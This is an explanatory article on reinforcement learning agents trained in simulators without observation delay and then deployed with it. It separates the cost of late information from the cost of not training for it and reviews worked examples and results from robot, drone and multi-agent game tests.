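# Reinforcement learning agents trained without observation delay and deployed with it

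## Observation delay and why training usually leaves it out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most of this training happens in simulators, which give the agent an exactly up-to-date description of its surroundings. A deployed robot or vehicle works from older information, because cameras, networks, processors and motors all take time. Observation delay is the lag between the state of the world and the agent's latest observation of it. An agent trained without this delay can fail when it is present, even if the agent had mastered the task and the physics are unchanged.

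### A pole on a cart

A standard exercise in the field, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, is to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays too far from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Each step covers 20 milliseconds of simulated time.

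The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. The return is the total reward of an episode, here at most 500. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The cart and pole satisfy this assumption because their positions and velocities determine the motion. A policy for an MDP therefore needs no memory,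 provided the state it receives is the current one.

### The simulator that waits

Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the long-dominant OpenAI Gym, is a common interface between learning algorithms and simulators. As Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe it, an episode runs like this:

1. A call to `reset` puts the pole near upright and returns the first observation.
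2. The policy computes an action. No simulated time passes.
3. A call to `step` applies the action to the same state that the policy has just received, computes the next state, and returns a new observation and a reward.
4. The policy computes again, and so on until the episode ends.

The `step` call is "the only mechanism of moving the simulation forward", so a policy that takes a minute per decision produces the same episode as one that takes a millisecond, if both choose the same actions. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* teaches newcomers this loop. *dm_control* (2020), which describes another widely used set of simulated control tasks, has a run loop that alternates between agent and environment in the same way.

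In standard training, the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until the next observation arrives. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this turn-based interaction. It accurately describes some problems. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) gives the examples of chess and Go, where the position doesn't change until somebody moves. A falling pole, however, keeps falling while the agent selects an action. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MDPs as typically "pausable", and Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, call this assumption unrealistic for environments that change without waiting for the agent.

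The learning algorithms don't require developers to leave out observation delay. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a fixed delay to existing simulators with a small wrapper, a queue that holds back each state for a set number of steps before passing it to the agent. Some simulators also run in real time by design. But the default is zero delay, and a developer who wants to add delay has to decide how much, which requires measurements from a machine that may not exist yet.

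### Where the delay comes from

The delay between an event and the agent's response comes from the sensor, the transmission of its reading, the computation of the policy, and the transmission and execution of the command. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020) measured some of these delays on small devices, including DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale self-driving model car.

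| What Sandha and colleagues measured | Time |
|---|---|
| DeepRacer camera, interval between frames at a nominal 30 per second | 20–45 ms |
| The same camera at 15 per second | 62–71 ms |
| DeepRacer's default policy on the car's graphics processor | 15–20 ms |
| The same policy on the main processor | up to 34 ms |
| Simple network on a GAP8 microcontroller, with 2 and with 4 convolutional layers | about 7 and 55 ms |
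| Two-layer network on an Intel accelerator stick, alone and alongside other tasks | about 2 and 16 ms |

The same policy on the same car can take twice as long to run on one chip as on another. Power management and the scheduling of other programs add further variation. Sandha and colleagues assumed communication delays were small and counted them as part of the computation time, so they give no separate figures for the network or the motors.

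Whether a 20-millisecond delay is long depends on how fast the controlled system changes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tokamak, a fusion device whose plasma changes on a timescale of about 0.1 milliseconds, so a network that takes 1 millisecond to respond is ten such intervals late. They put the delay of human nerve signals at around 150 milliseconds, yet people can still play the piano. Researchers therefore usually measure delay in environment steps, rounding up. The DeepRacer policy's delay of 15 to 34 milliseconds would be one or two steps in the cart-and-pole task.

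A two-step delay can do a lot of harm. Suppose a knock leaves the upright pole falling to the right at 0.3 radians per second. With the simulator's standard masses and force, one push to the right changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second to the left, so an agent with current observations needs only one push. If observations arrive two steps late, the next two after the first push date from before it took effect and still show the pole falling to the right. A delay-blind policy, which treats the latest observation as the current state, therefore pushes right twice more. After these three pushes, the pole is falling to the left at almost 0.6 radians per second, ignoring gravity over so short a time.

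### Kinds of delay, and the augmented state

With a fixed delay of $d$ steps, the agent receives the state $s_{t-d}$ at every step $t$. A random delay varies from one observation to the next, so observations can arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the state from step 2 takes three steps to arrive and the state from step 3 takes only one, so the newer state arrives first. The paper therefore distinguishes between when the environment generates a state, when the agent observes it, and when the agent uses it.

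Delay is observed if the agent knows how old its information is, for instance from a timestamp, and unobserved if it does not. Sandha and colleagues say that a robot can accurately measure its own sampling interval and computation time while it runs. Wang and colleagues are more cautious because some sensors do not support timestamps and some network messages do not include them.

In the example of the pole, the agent went wrong because it took no account of the pushes it had already made. Those pushes are no secret to it. The augmented state puts them back:

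$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, a_{t-d+1},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1})$$

The augmented state $x_t$ consists of the last observed state, $s_{t-d}$, and all actions chosen since. The transition probabilities give the distribution of $s_{t-d+1}$ from $s_{t-d}$ and the first action, then the distribution of $s_{t-d+2}$ from that result and the second action, and so on up to the present. Older observations add no information about the current state. With a known fixed delay $d$, the problem is therefore an MDP with state $x_t$, and ordinary algorithms apply. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) derives reductions of this kind for constant and random delays, in which the new MDP differs from the old one only in the size of its state space.

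When the delay is fixed, the latest observed state and the actions taken since then are all the agent needs to choose its next action, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the delay. With two actions, each observed state has four possible sequences for a delay of two steps and 1,024 for a delay of ten. This growth has motivated much of the later work on estimating the present state from old observations. Wang and colleagues extend the result to random delays by storing as many actions as the longest possible delay, but their argument seems to require that the agent observe the delay. If the agent cannot tell how old the latest state is, earlier observations can help it estimate that age, so the latest state and the stored actions no longer contain all the relevant information.

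### Why only the total counts, and for whom

Delay can also come from a slow motor, which delays the action, or a slow network, which adds delay between observation and action. For a single agent, it mostly does not matter where the delay occurs. Wang and colleagues, restating a result of Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, show that only the sum of observation, computation and action delay affects the decision problem. An action that takes effect at step $t$ is based on the state from step $t-d$, whether the observation arrived late or the command took effect late. In both cases the agent also knows its own commands up to step $t-1$. Ramstedt and Pal likewise show that an agent that takes exactly one step to compute is equivalent to one with a constant delay of one step.

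The equivalence between observation delay and action delay has conditions that papers often leave unstated. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2003 proof assumes an endless task and rewards that also arrive late. In a finite episode, an agent with late observations can act at once, though blindly, while one with late actions has to wait for its first command to take effect. In a grid-world test with two agents, one of them three steps late, this wait lowered the average return from −1 to −4. Late actions also complicate learning, because a standard algorithm credits each reward to the action just chosen instead of the one that earned it several steps earlier, and the programmer has to store past decisions and realign them. The equivalence therefore covers what policies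 can achieve but doesn't guarantee that training will find them equally easily.

With several agents, the equivalence is in dispute. In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue, without proving it, that the equivalence cannot hold because each agent's action delay is independent of the others' and each agent's actions change the state they all share. Different parts of one observation can also have different ages, with a distant teammate's position older than a near one's. Sintes and colleagues prove an equivalence for cooperating agents, even when each agent has a different delay. Their proof requires constant delays and policies that use the full history of observations and actions and start from matching information. It refutes Fu and colleagues' claim for constant delays but leaves open the random delays that they were mainly concerned with.

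The full history soon becomes too large to use, and the shorter augmented state is enough only if no agent's actions affect another agent's movements. When Sintes and colleagues let the agents in the grid world block each other, training with delayed observations and training with delayed actions led to different results. In a more practical test, they used delayed observations to train two simulated walking robots to carry a package together, then ran the same policy over 300 episodes with actions delayed by the same amount. The return hardly fell, even though these robots clearly affect each other. But the test covered only one environment, and the policy had already trained with that amount of delay. They did not test how a policy trained without delay performs when delay is added.

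### Problems that resemble observation delay

A chess program that receives a reward only at the end of the game has a delayed reward, but its view of the board is current. Delayed rewards make training harder because the algorithm must work out which actions led to them, but the finished policy does not use rewards.

Slow sampling means that observations arrive rarely, while delay means that they are already old when they arrive. A camera can record a hundred frames per second and still deliver each one a second late. In practice, slow sampling also leaves the agent with older information, because the last frame ages until the next one arrives. Riemer and colleagues separate the two effects by dividing the performance lost to slow computation into a part from acting rarely and a part from acting late. When the agent acts rarely, a default such as standing still or repeating the last action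 fills the gaps. Running several copies of the network with staggered starting times can eliminate the first part of the lost performance, but each action is still based on an old observation.

Noise is also different from delay. Averaging several readings helps when a sensor is noisy, but it can't correct a delay, because even an exact reading would describe a past state. When both occur, according to *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999), it is enough for the agent to keep a probability distribution over the state $k$ steps ago, where $k$ is the delay, along with all its actions since then.

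Packet loss can act as a random delay. If a camera frame is lost and the agent keeps using the previous one, that frame gets a step older with every step. A quantity that no observation contains is a different problem from delay. An agent that receives the pole's angle but not its angular velocity can recover the velocity from two successive angles, so old observations help in this case. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026), a survey, treats delay as a structured form of partial observability, the wider problem that includes both cases.

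Some robots can also stop while they compute, though a balancing robot cannot. If an arm halts above a table on which nothing else moves, its observation is still current when it resumes, and it loses only time. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) likewise built timed versions of Go and Hex in which the board stays still while the player's clock runs.

### Delay mismatch

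A delay mismatch is a difference between the delays an agent experiences in training and in deployment. Usually the agent trains without delay and is deployed with some, but a policy that trains with three steps of delay and runs with one is also mismatched. The states, actions, transition probabilities and reward stay the same, and only the timing of information changes. Muppidi and colleagues make the same point about real-time settings in general, where the MDP and the return are unchanged but the agent and environment exchange actions differently.

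Observation delay differs from better-known problems in moving a policy from simulation to a robot, such as wrong friction or unrealistic camera images. A simulator could model all of those exactly and still produce a policy that fails. Each late observation is an accurate record of an earlier state and, at first, resembles observations the policy saw many times in training, so the problem may not be detectable from any single observation. The problem is the staleness gap, the difference between the state the agent observes and the state in which its action takes effect. Any agent with late information would lose some performance, however well it had prepared, and the rest of the loss comes from not having trained for the delay.

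## The cost of late information and the cost of not expecting it

Suppose a policy earns a return of 100 in a simulator without delay and 30 on a machine whose observations are two steps old. More training can recover only the part of this drop that occurs because the policy wasn't prepared for the delay.

To separate that part from the loss that any agent would suffer, write $J_d(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when observations are $d$ steps old, $J_d^*$ for the highest return that any policy can reach at that delay, and $\pi_0$ for the best policy without delay. The loss of the undelayed policy is then

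$$J_0^* - J_d(\pi_0) = \underbrace{(J_0^* - J_d^*)}_{\text{cost of delay}} + \underbrace{(J_d^* - J_d(\pi_0))}_{\text{cost of mismatch}}$$

The equation only adds and subtracts $J_d^*$, but it is useful because neither part can be negative. The cost of mismatch can't be negative because $J_d^*$ is the best return available at delay $d$. The cost of delay can't be negative either, which the field had long taken for granted before Liotet (2023) proved it in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with a delay of one step can behave as if its delay were three, by remembering each observation and waiting two more steps before using it. It can therefore earn whatever the best three-step agent earns, provided both tasks start from the same states with the same opening actions. So the cost of delay never falls as the delay grows, although the cost of mismatch can.

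Nobody can compute $J_d^*$ for a walking robot, so researchers use the performance of the best delay-aware agent they managed to train instead. If that agent learned badly, they overestimate the cost of delay and underestimate the cost of mismatch.

### Three experiments that look alike

Papers on reinforcement learning under delay report three different experiments, often in similar words:

- **Trained without delay, tested with it.** This measures $J_d(\pi_0)$, so the loss includes both parts.
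- **Trained with delay, but delay-blind.** The policy still takes the latest observation as current, but its training included the consequences of the delay, so it can adapt, for instance by making gentler corrections.
- **Trained with delay, and delay-aware.** The policy also receives its own recent actions, or an estimate of the present state. Its return is an estimate of $J_d^*$.

The undelayed policy is one of the possible delay-blind policies. With perfect training, a delay-blind policy trained with the delay would therefore do at least as well as the undelayed one, and a delay-aware policy would do at least as well as either.

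In a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, each agent trained with the same delay it faced in the test, so the results don't show how policies trained without delay would perform. The study ran standard, delay-blind algorithms on four simulated walking and running tasks. A single step of delay substantially reduced their performance, and delays of more than four steps led to "catastrophic failure". The table gives some of the scores for fixed delays, as percentages of what soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, achieved without delay.

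| Agent in the tests of Wang and colleagues | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC, delay-blind | 100 | 40.3 | 20.5 | 5.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Delay-blind policy, critic trained on true states | 99.2 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 46.7 | 32.3 |
| Delay-aware policy, critic trained on true states | 100.8 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 64.7 |

SAC trains two networks: the policy and a critic, which estimates future return and guides the policy's training but is not used in deployment. All the late observations have arrived by the end of an episode, so the critic can then learn from the true states. At a delay of one step, that change alone raised the score from 40.3% (first row) to 92.9% (middle row), even though the policy still saw only the old observation. Most of standard SAC's loss at one step therefore came from how it learned rather than from the age of the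 information. Also giving the policy its past actions made no difference at one step, but at eight steps it raised the score from 46.7% to 85.0%.

Delay-aware agents can also learn badly. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, trained one agent that ignored the delay and another that received the augmented state, which contains everything the best policy needs. On Atari games with a delay of 25 steps, the augmented-state agent did no better than the one that ignored the delay. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026) found that the augmented state did worse. Under random delays from a simulated network, SAC with an augmented state reached a return of 128 on a running task called HalfCheetah, while delay-blind SAC reached 2,064. The comparison isn't quite fair,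 because the augmented agent had to wait out the worst-case delay before every action, but it is still a reason not to treat any delay-aware score as $J_d^*$.

### A light that alternates

Small examples avoid this difficulty because the best policy is known exactly. In one example, a light switches between on and off at every step, and an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly names the current state. Without delay, the best policy is to name the observed state.

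With a delay of one step, the observation always shows the opposite of the current state, so copying it scores 0%. With two steps, the light has switched twice, so the observation is right again and copying scores 100%. Copying continues to score 100% at even delays and 0% at odd ones. An agent that knows the delay always scores 100%, because it copies at even delays and names the opposite at odd ones. The delay itself therefore causes no loss, and all the loss comes from the mismatch between training and deployment. The loss also does not grow steadily with the delay, since it is total at three steps and zero at four.

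More current information can also hurt performance. An agent trained with a one-step delay has learned to name the opposite of what it sees, so it scores 0% when its observations are current.

The light is the limiting case of a two-state MDP that Derman and colleagues analyse, in which the state switches at each step with probability $p$, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The best policy names whichever state is more likely, given what the agent saw $d$ steps ago, and it is right with probability

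$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^d}{2}$$

Copying is right whenever the number of switches in $d$ steps is even, which has probability $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2p)^d\right)$. The two formulas agree at even delays and differ by $(2p-1)^d$ at odd ones. For $p = 0.9$ they give these success rates:

| Delay | Best policy | Copying | Cost of delay | Cost of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
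| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.512 |
| 9 | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0 |

Even a little randomness creates a cost of delay, which rises towards one half as the old observation becomes less informative. The cost of mismatch shrinks at the same time, even among odd delays alone. With a delay of nine steps, the best-prepared agent is close to guessing, so an unprepared one does only slightly worse.

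### A number that drifts

The light ignores what the agent does. In most control problems, the agent's own actions change the state, and a mistimed correction creates a new error. The simplest system of this sort has a single number $x$ as its state:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the agent's correction and $w(t)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent from step to step. Each step has cost $x^2 + u^2$, so the agent should keep $x$ near zero without making large corrections. We measure performance by the average cost per step over a long run. Because lower is better, the order of each subtraction in the split is reversed.

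**No delay.** Try a policy that corrects a fixed fraction of the error, $u = -kx$. The state then follows $x(t+1) = (1-k)x(t) + w(t)$, and its long-run variance $V$ satisfies $V = (1-k)^2 V + 1$. This gives $V = 1/(k(2-k))$ and an average cost of

$$\frac{1+k^2}{k(2-k)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k^2 + k - 1 = 0$, so $k = 0.618$ and the average cost is 1.618. By the standard theory of linear systems with quadratic costs, no other kind of policy has a lower average cost.

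**The same policy, one step late.** The correction now rests on the previous state, so $x(t+1) = x(t) - kx(t-1) + w(t)$. Let $C$ be the average product of two successive states. Multiplying the equation by $x(t)$ and averaging gives $C = V - kC$. Squaring it and averaging gives $V = V + k^2V - 2kC + 1$. Together they yield

$$V = \frac{1+k}{k(1-k)(2+k)}$$

For $k = 0.618$ this is 2.618, compared with 1.171 without delay. The average cost is $(1+k^2)V = 3.618$.

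When the same policy acts on observations that are two steps old, the state follows $x(t+1) = x(t) - kx(t-2) + w(t)$. After a single disturbance of size 1 with no further noise, the state stays at 1 for two more steps because the agent is still reacting to observations from before the disturbance. It then falls to 0.38, −0.24, −0.85 and −1.09 before rising again, and reaches 1.10 eleven steps after the disturbance. The state keeps swinging between roughly these limits indefinitely, because each correction arrives late enough to sustain the swing it was meant to damp. With fresh noise at every step, the swings from successive disturbances add up. The expected cost per step rises by about 0.84 with each step, so the long-run average cost has no upper limit.

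**A delay-aware policy.** The agent knows its own corrections, so it can add them to the last state it observed:

$$\hat{x}(t) = x(t-d) + u(t-d) + \cdots + u(t-1)$$

This estimate misses only the last $d$ noise terms, so its error has variance $d$, and no policy can reduce that. One step later the estimate becomes $\hat{x}(t+1) = \hat{x}(t) + u(t) + w(t-d)$. That is the original system again, with the estimate in place of the state and older noise of the same variance. Because the error is independent of the estimate, the average cost splits into

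$$E[x^2] + E[u^2] = \left(E[\hat{x}^2] + E[u^2]\right) + d$$

The bracket is the undelayed problem, whose minimum is 1.618. The best policy is therefore $u = -0.618\,\hat{x}$, and it costs $1.618 + d$.

**A delay-blind policy trained with the delay** still applies $u = -kx$ to the old observation, but training can find a better $k$. At a delay of one step, the formula for $V$ above gives the lowest cost at about $k = 0.385$. The same calculation for two steps gives about $k = 0.265$.

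| Delay | Undelayed policy | Best delay-blind linear policy for this delay | Best delay-aware policy | Cost of delay | Cost of mismatch for the undelayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.618 | 2.82 | 2.618 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no limit | 4.18 | 3.618 | 2 | no limit |

With a one-step delay, the undelayed policy loses 2, of which 1 is due to late information and 1 to not expecting the delay. The delay-aware policy loses the same amount with a two-step delay, so in this system, accounting for the delay makes up for one extra step of it.

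With a two-step delay, the three experiments would lead to very different conclusions. A researcher who trained a delay-blind policy with the delay would find an average cost of 4.18, not far above the best possible 3.618, and might conclude that ignoring the delay does little harm. A policy trained in an undelayed simulator would differ only in the value of $k$, but its cost on the same system would grow without limit. A researcher could also overestimate the harm, because a delay-blind agent can score terribly due to its training method, as Wang and colleagues' standard SAC did. Neither the 4.18 nor the SAC score can replace a direct test of a policy trained without delay.

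### Why the cost of delay depends on noise

In the drifting system, delay worsens the agent's performance by exactly the variance of the noise it has not yet seen. Without noise, the agent could work out the present state from the old one and its own actions, so late observations would not worsen its performance.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, give a more general account. They bound the cost of delay, which they call the gap, by a sum over the steps of an episode. The central term in the sum compares two averages over $b$, the probabilities that the agent can assign to the current state given its information:

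$$E_{s\sim b}\left[\max_a r(s,a)\right] - \max_a E_{s\sim b}\left[r(s,a)\right]$$

The first average is for an agent that sees the state and picks the best action for it. The second is for an agent that must pick one action for all the states it considers possible. If only one state is possible, the averages are equal. A further term accounts for the two agents ending up in different situations. Like the difference between the averages, this term is zero when nothing is random.

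Wikman and colleagues give the clearest example of delay greatly reducing the best possible return. Someone flips a fair coin at every step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that is showing. Without delay, the agent is always right. With a delay of one step, it has to guess a flip it hasn't seen, which halves the best possible return. A delay of ten steps reduces it no further, because the agent is already guessing at random.

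The damage need not begin at the first step. Chen and colleagues construct a task in which $d$ steps of delay are free and $d+1$ steps are expensive, for any positive $d$ shorter than the episode. The state is 1 or 2 with equal probability and stays put through step $d+1$. The episode's only reward, worth 1, comes at step $d+1$ for choosing the action that matches the state. With a delay of $d$, the first observation arrives at that very step and the agent collects the full reward. With one more step of delay, the observation comes too late and every policy is right only half the time. Over $K$ episodes, the average loss is at least

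$$\frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2K}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 0.46.

This task is the reverse of the alternating light. At a delay of $d$ the old observation is still accurate, so the undelayed policy, which matches its action to the observed state, does as well as any other. At a delay of $d+1$ the observation no longer helps any policy choose its action. All the loss comes from the delay itself, and preparing for the delay would not recover any of it. The example depends on a hard deadline, and a task that spreads its rewards over many steps would usually lose them more gradually. But it rules out extrapolation as a general method, because a developer who measured no loss at every delay up to $d$ would still not know what happens at $d+1$.

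Chen and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 20 states in a row and five actions, where the agent earns rewards in the two middle states. They report a larger gap when moves succeed with probability 0.8 than when they succeed with probability 0.99, for example 0.32 against 0.21 at a delay setting of three. The direction fits the theory, but the support is weak because, in the environment as they describe it, one action moves the agent towards the middle from every state. Always choosing that action is optimal and requires no observations, so delay should not reduce the agent's reward at either noise level. The reported gaps probably have another source, perhaps the random actions at the start of the test.

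Wikman and colleagues provide a better comparison. Most papers on delay use simulated robots with deterministic physics, so in theory the best return is the same with and without delay. To test the effect of noise, Wikman and colleagues added random disturbances to the robots' actions, with a standard deviation set as a percentage of each action's range. They then trained BPQL, a delay-aware algorithm for constant delays, separately for each delay and noise level. The table gives the best average return from each training, for HalfCheetah and for Humanoid, a two-legged walker.

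| Robot and noise | 3 steps | 6 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 8,159 | 6,027 | 5,778 | 5,862 | 5,730 | 5,774 | 3,903 |
| HalfCheetah, 20% | 4,929 | 3,192 | 2,903 | 1,907 | 2,042 | 1,776 | 1,301 |
| Humanoid, none | 5,266 | 5,417 | 5,483 | 5,384 | 5,207 | 4,837 | 3,639 |
| Humanoid, 2.5% | 5,292 | 5,462 | 5,385 | 5,457 | 1,692 | 2,200 | 740 |

As the delay grew from 6 to 21 steps, HalfCheetah's return fell by 4% without noise and by 44% with heavy noise. With very slight noise, Humanoid's return held steady up to 15 steps, then fell by more than two thirds at 18. A robot that has to stay upright faces something like the deadline in the constructed task, because a correction after the fall is too late to help. All these agents trained with the delay they faced and were designed to account for it, so none of the loss comes from a mismatch between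 training and deployment.

Some of the loss also comes from imperfect training rather than the delay itself. On HalfCheetah without noise, BPQL's return fell by a quarter when the delay rose from 3 to 6 steps, though in theory it should have lost almost nothing. BPQL evidently learned a worse policy at the longer delay even though a better one existed. Some return is also lost at the start of an episode, when the agent has to act before its first observation arrives. In the cart-and-pole task, Derman and colleagues found that random opening actions made the pole fall in about ten steps, so they used a policy trained without delay to choose the opening actions.

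Slight noise does not guarantee a small loss from delay either. Liotet cites a bound by Walsh and colleagues for nearly deterministic tasks, in which every action has one outcome with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. An agent that predicts the present state and then acts as if there were no delay loses at most $\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $99R_{\max}$, which is 99% of the highest possible discounted return, $100R_{\max}$.

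These results make the choice of test environment important for a policy trained in an undelayed simulator. If the test adds delay to a deterministic simulator, almost all of the policy's loss in performance comes from not having been trained to expect the delay, and better training could in principle remove it. On a real robot with slipping feet and gusts of wind, part of the loss would remain however the policy was trained. A developer who tested delay-aware training only in the deterministic simulator would therefore overestimate its benefit on the robot.

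## What happens when agents trained without delay are tested with it

To measure how much an unexpected delay hurts performance, a test should add delay to a policy trained without it and change nothing else. Most researchers who work on delay want to train agents that cope with it, so they often cover the failure of agents trained without delay in a sentence or a single figure. Several existing tests also changed something besides the delay, such as how long each action lasts or whether the robot pauses while it computes.

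### Legged robots

Sandha and colleagues trained policies for the running robot HalfCheetah in a standard simulator, where every action lasts 4.12 milliseconds and takes effect at once. Three of the policies had no memory, and another three were recurrent, meaning that the network carries information from one step to the next. The recurrent policies collected more reward under training conditions, but both kinds failed once the latency reached 8.24 milliseconds, or two simulator steps. In principle, a network with memory could keep track of its recent actions and allow for the delay. But these networks were trained without any delay, so they were never rewarded for doing so.

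This test lengthened the agent's actions as well as delaying its observations. Sandha and colleagues wanted the agent to act on every observation, so they increased the interval between observations to match the latency. At a latency of 8.24 milliseconds, each action started two simulator steps late and lasted two steps instead of one. An action held for twice as long moves a leg further than it did in training, even if the observation is current. Only the 4.12-millisecond setting, a delay of one step, added delay without lengthening the actions, and Sandha and colleagues don't list it among the failures. So these policies fail on a computer that needs 8 milliseconds per decision, but it is unclear how much of that is due to old observations.

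*Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Berseth and colleagues, 2018) trained a walking policy on a simulated model of Cassie, a two-legged robot built by Agility Robotics. Without delay, the policy earned a reward of about 250 out of a possible 300 per episode of about ten seconds. It still averaged 247 over ten runs when its state information was 5 milliseconds old, but with a delay of 10 milliseconds the robot quickly fell.

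Ten milliseconds is less than a third of a step for this policy, which chooses new target angles for the joints only every 32 milliseconds. Between these decisions, a simple controller sets the torque of each motor by the formula

$$\tau = P\,(a - p) - D\,v$$

where $a$ is the target angle from the policy, $p$ and $v$ are the measured angle and speed of the joint, and $P$ and $D$ are constants. This controller runs 2,000 times per second, and Xie and colleagues delayed its measurements as well. For the motor controller, 10 milliseconds is 20 steps. The robot may therefore have fallen because its motors reacted to old joint angles, however well the neural network coped. Xie and colleagues didn't delay the two separately, but a rough calculation points to the motors. A body balanced a metre above its feet tips over on a timescale of about $\sqrt{1/9.81} \approx 0.32$ seconds, so a lean grows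 by only about 3% in 10 milliseconds. When Sandha and colleagues cite the result, they mention the 10 milliseconds of sensing delay but not the motor controller.

Delays of this size are realistic. *Booster Gym* (2025), which introduces a training framework for humanoid robots, measured a delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a joint command and seeing the joint begin to move, and covers this range in training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) attributes part of the harm from delay to the timing of the gait. For instance, a correction meant for a foot in the air may arrive after the foot has landed. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much it reduces return.

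### Drones

A delay that is harmless in one task can cause a crash in another, even on the same machine. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) tests policies on three flight paths of increasing agility, with control delays unknown to the policies. These delays affect the action, which for a single agent is mostly equivalent to delaying the observation. Policies that command the total thrust and the rotation rates could hover with a delay of 60 milliseconds and no noticeable loss in performance, but the same delay led to a crash on the racing path. The benchmark records a crash as soon as one policy crashes, so the others may not have crashed.

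Policies that set the thrust of each rotor directly tolerated less delay than the others. This is probably because they have to keep the drone level themselves, while the others leave that to a lower-level controller that can react sooner. In the Cassie test, both the policy and the lower-level controller used old measurements.

*FlightBench* (2024) compares drones that navigate by camera. Its test environment runs the parts of the drone's software as separate programs that exchange messages, which adds about 45 milliseconds of delay. Some policies had trained without delay and others with random delays between 25 and 50 milliseconds. For two of the methods, training with delay improved both the success rate and the distance covered by more than 50% on the hardest test course. Both groups flew with the same delay, so the difference between them estimates how much performance is lost by training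 without it. This is probably an underestimate, because policies trained on a range of delays may not be the best possible for a delay of 45 milliseconds.

### Teams of agents in games

Fu and colleagues ran a more systematic test with teams of agents in games. They trained one team, which they call the Oracle, without delay, then tested it for 1,280 episodes at each of several fixed delays. They report these delays only in steps.

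Three of the games are simple tasks in which agents move around a plane for 25 steps. In Tag, three pursuers chase a faster target. In Spread, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Reference, two agents each know only the other's destination, so they have to communicate. The table gives the Oracle's average reward, where higher is better.

| Task | 0 steps | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
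|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 213.4 | 136.2 | 84.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Spread | −33.1 | −37.6 | −48.8 | −59.9 | −67.2 |
| Reference | −17.6 | −22.5 | −31.1 | −38.2 | −43.7 |

The other three games are battles from the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent controls one unit of an outnumbered team. For these games, the table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | 0 steps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
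|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 99.7 | 64.6 | 26.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 Marines against 6 Marines | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In two of the three battles, a team that won most of its games without delay won almost none with a delay of two steps. These agents also had recurrent networks, so memory without training for delay didn't prevent the losses here either. The win rate makes the change look somewhat more abrupt than it is, because a team that narrowly loses every battle scores the same as one that is wiped out at once.

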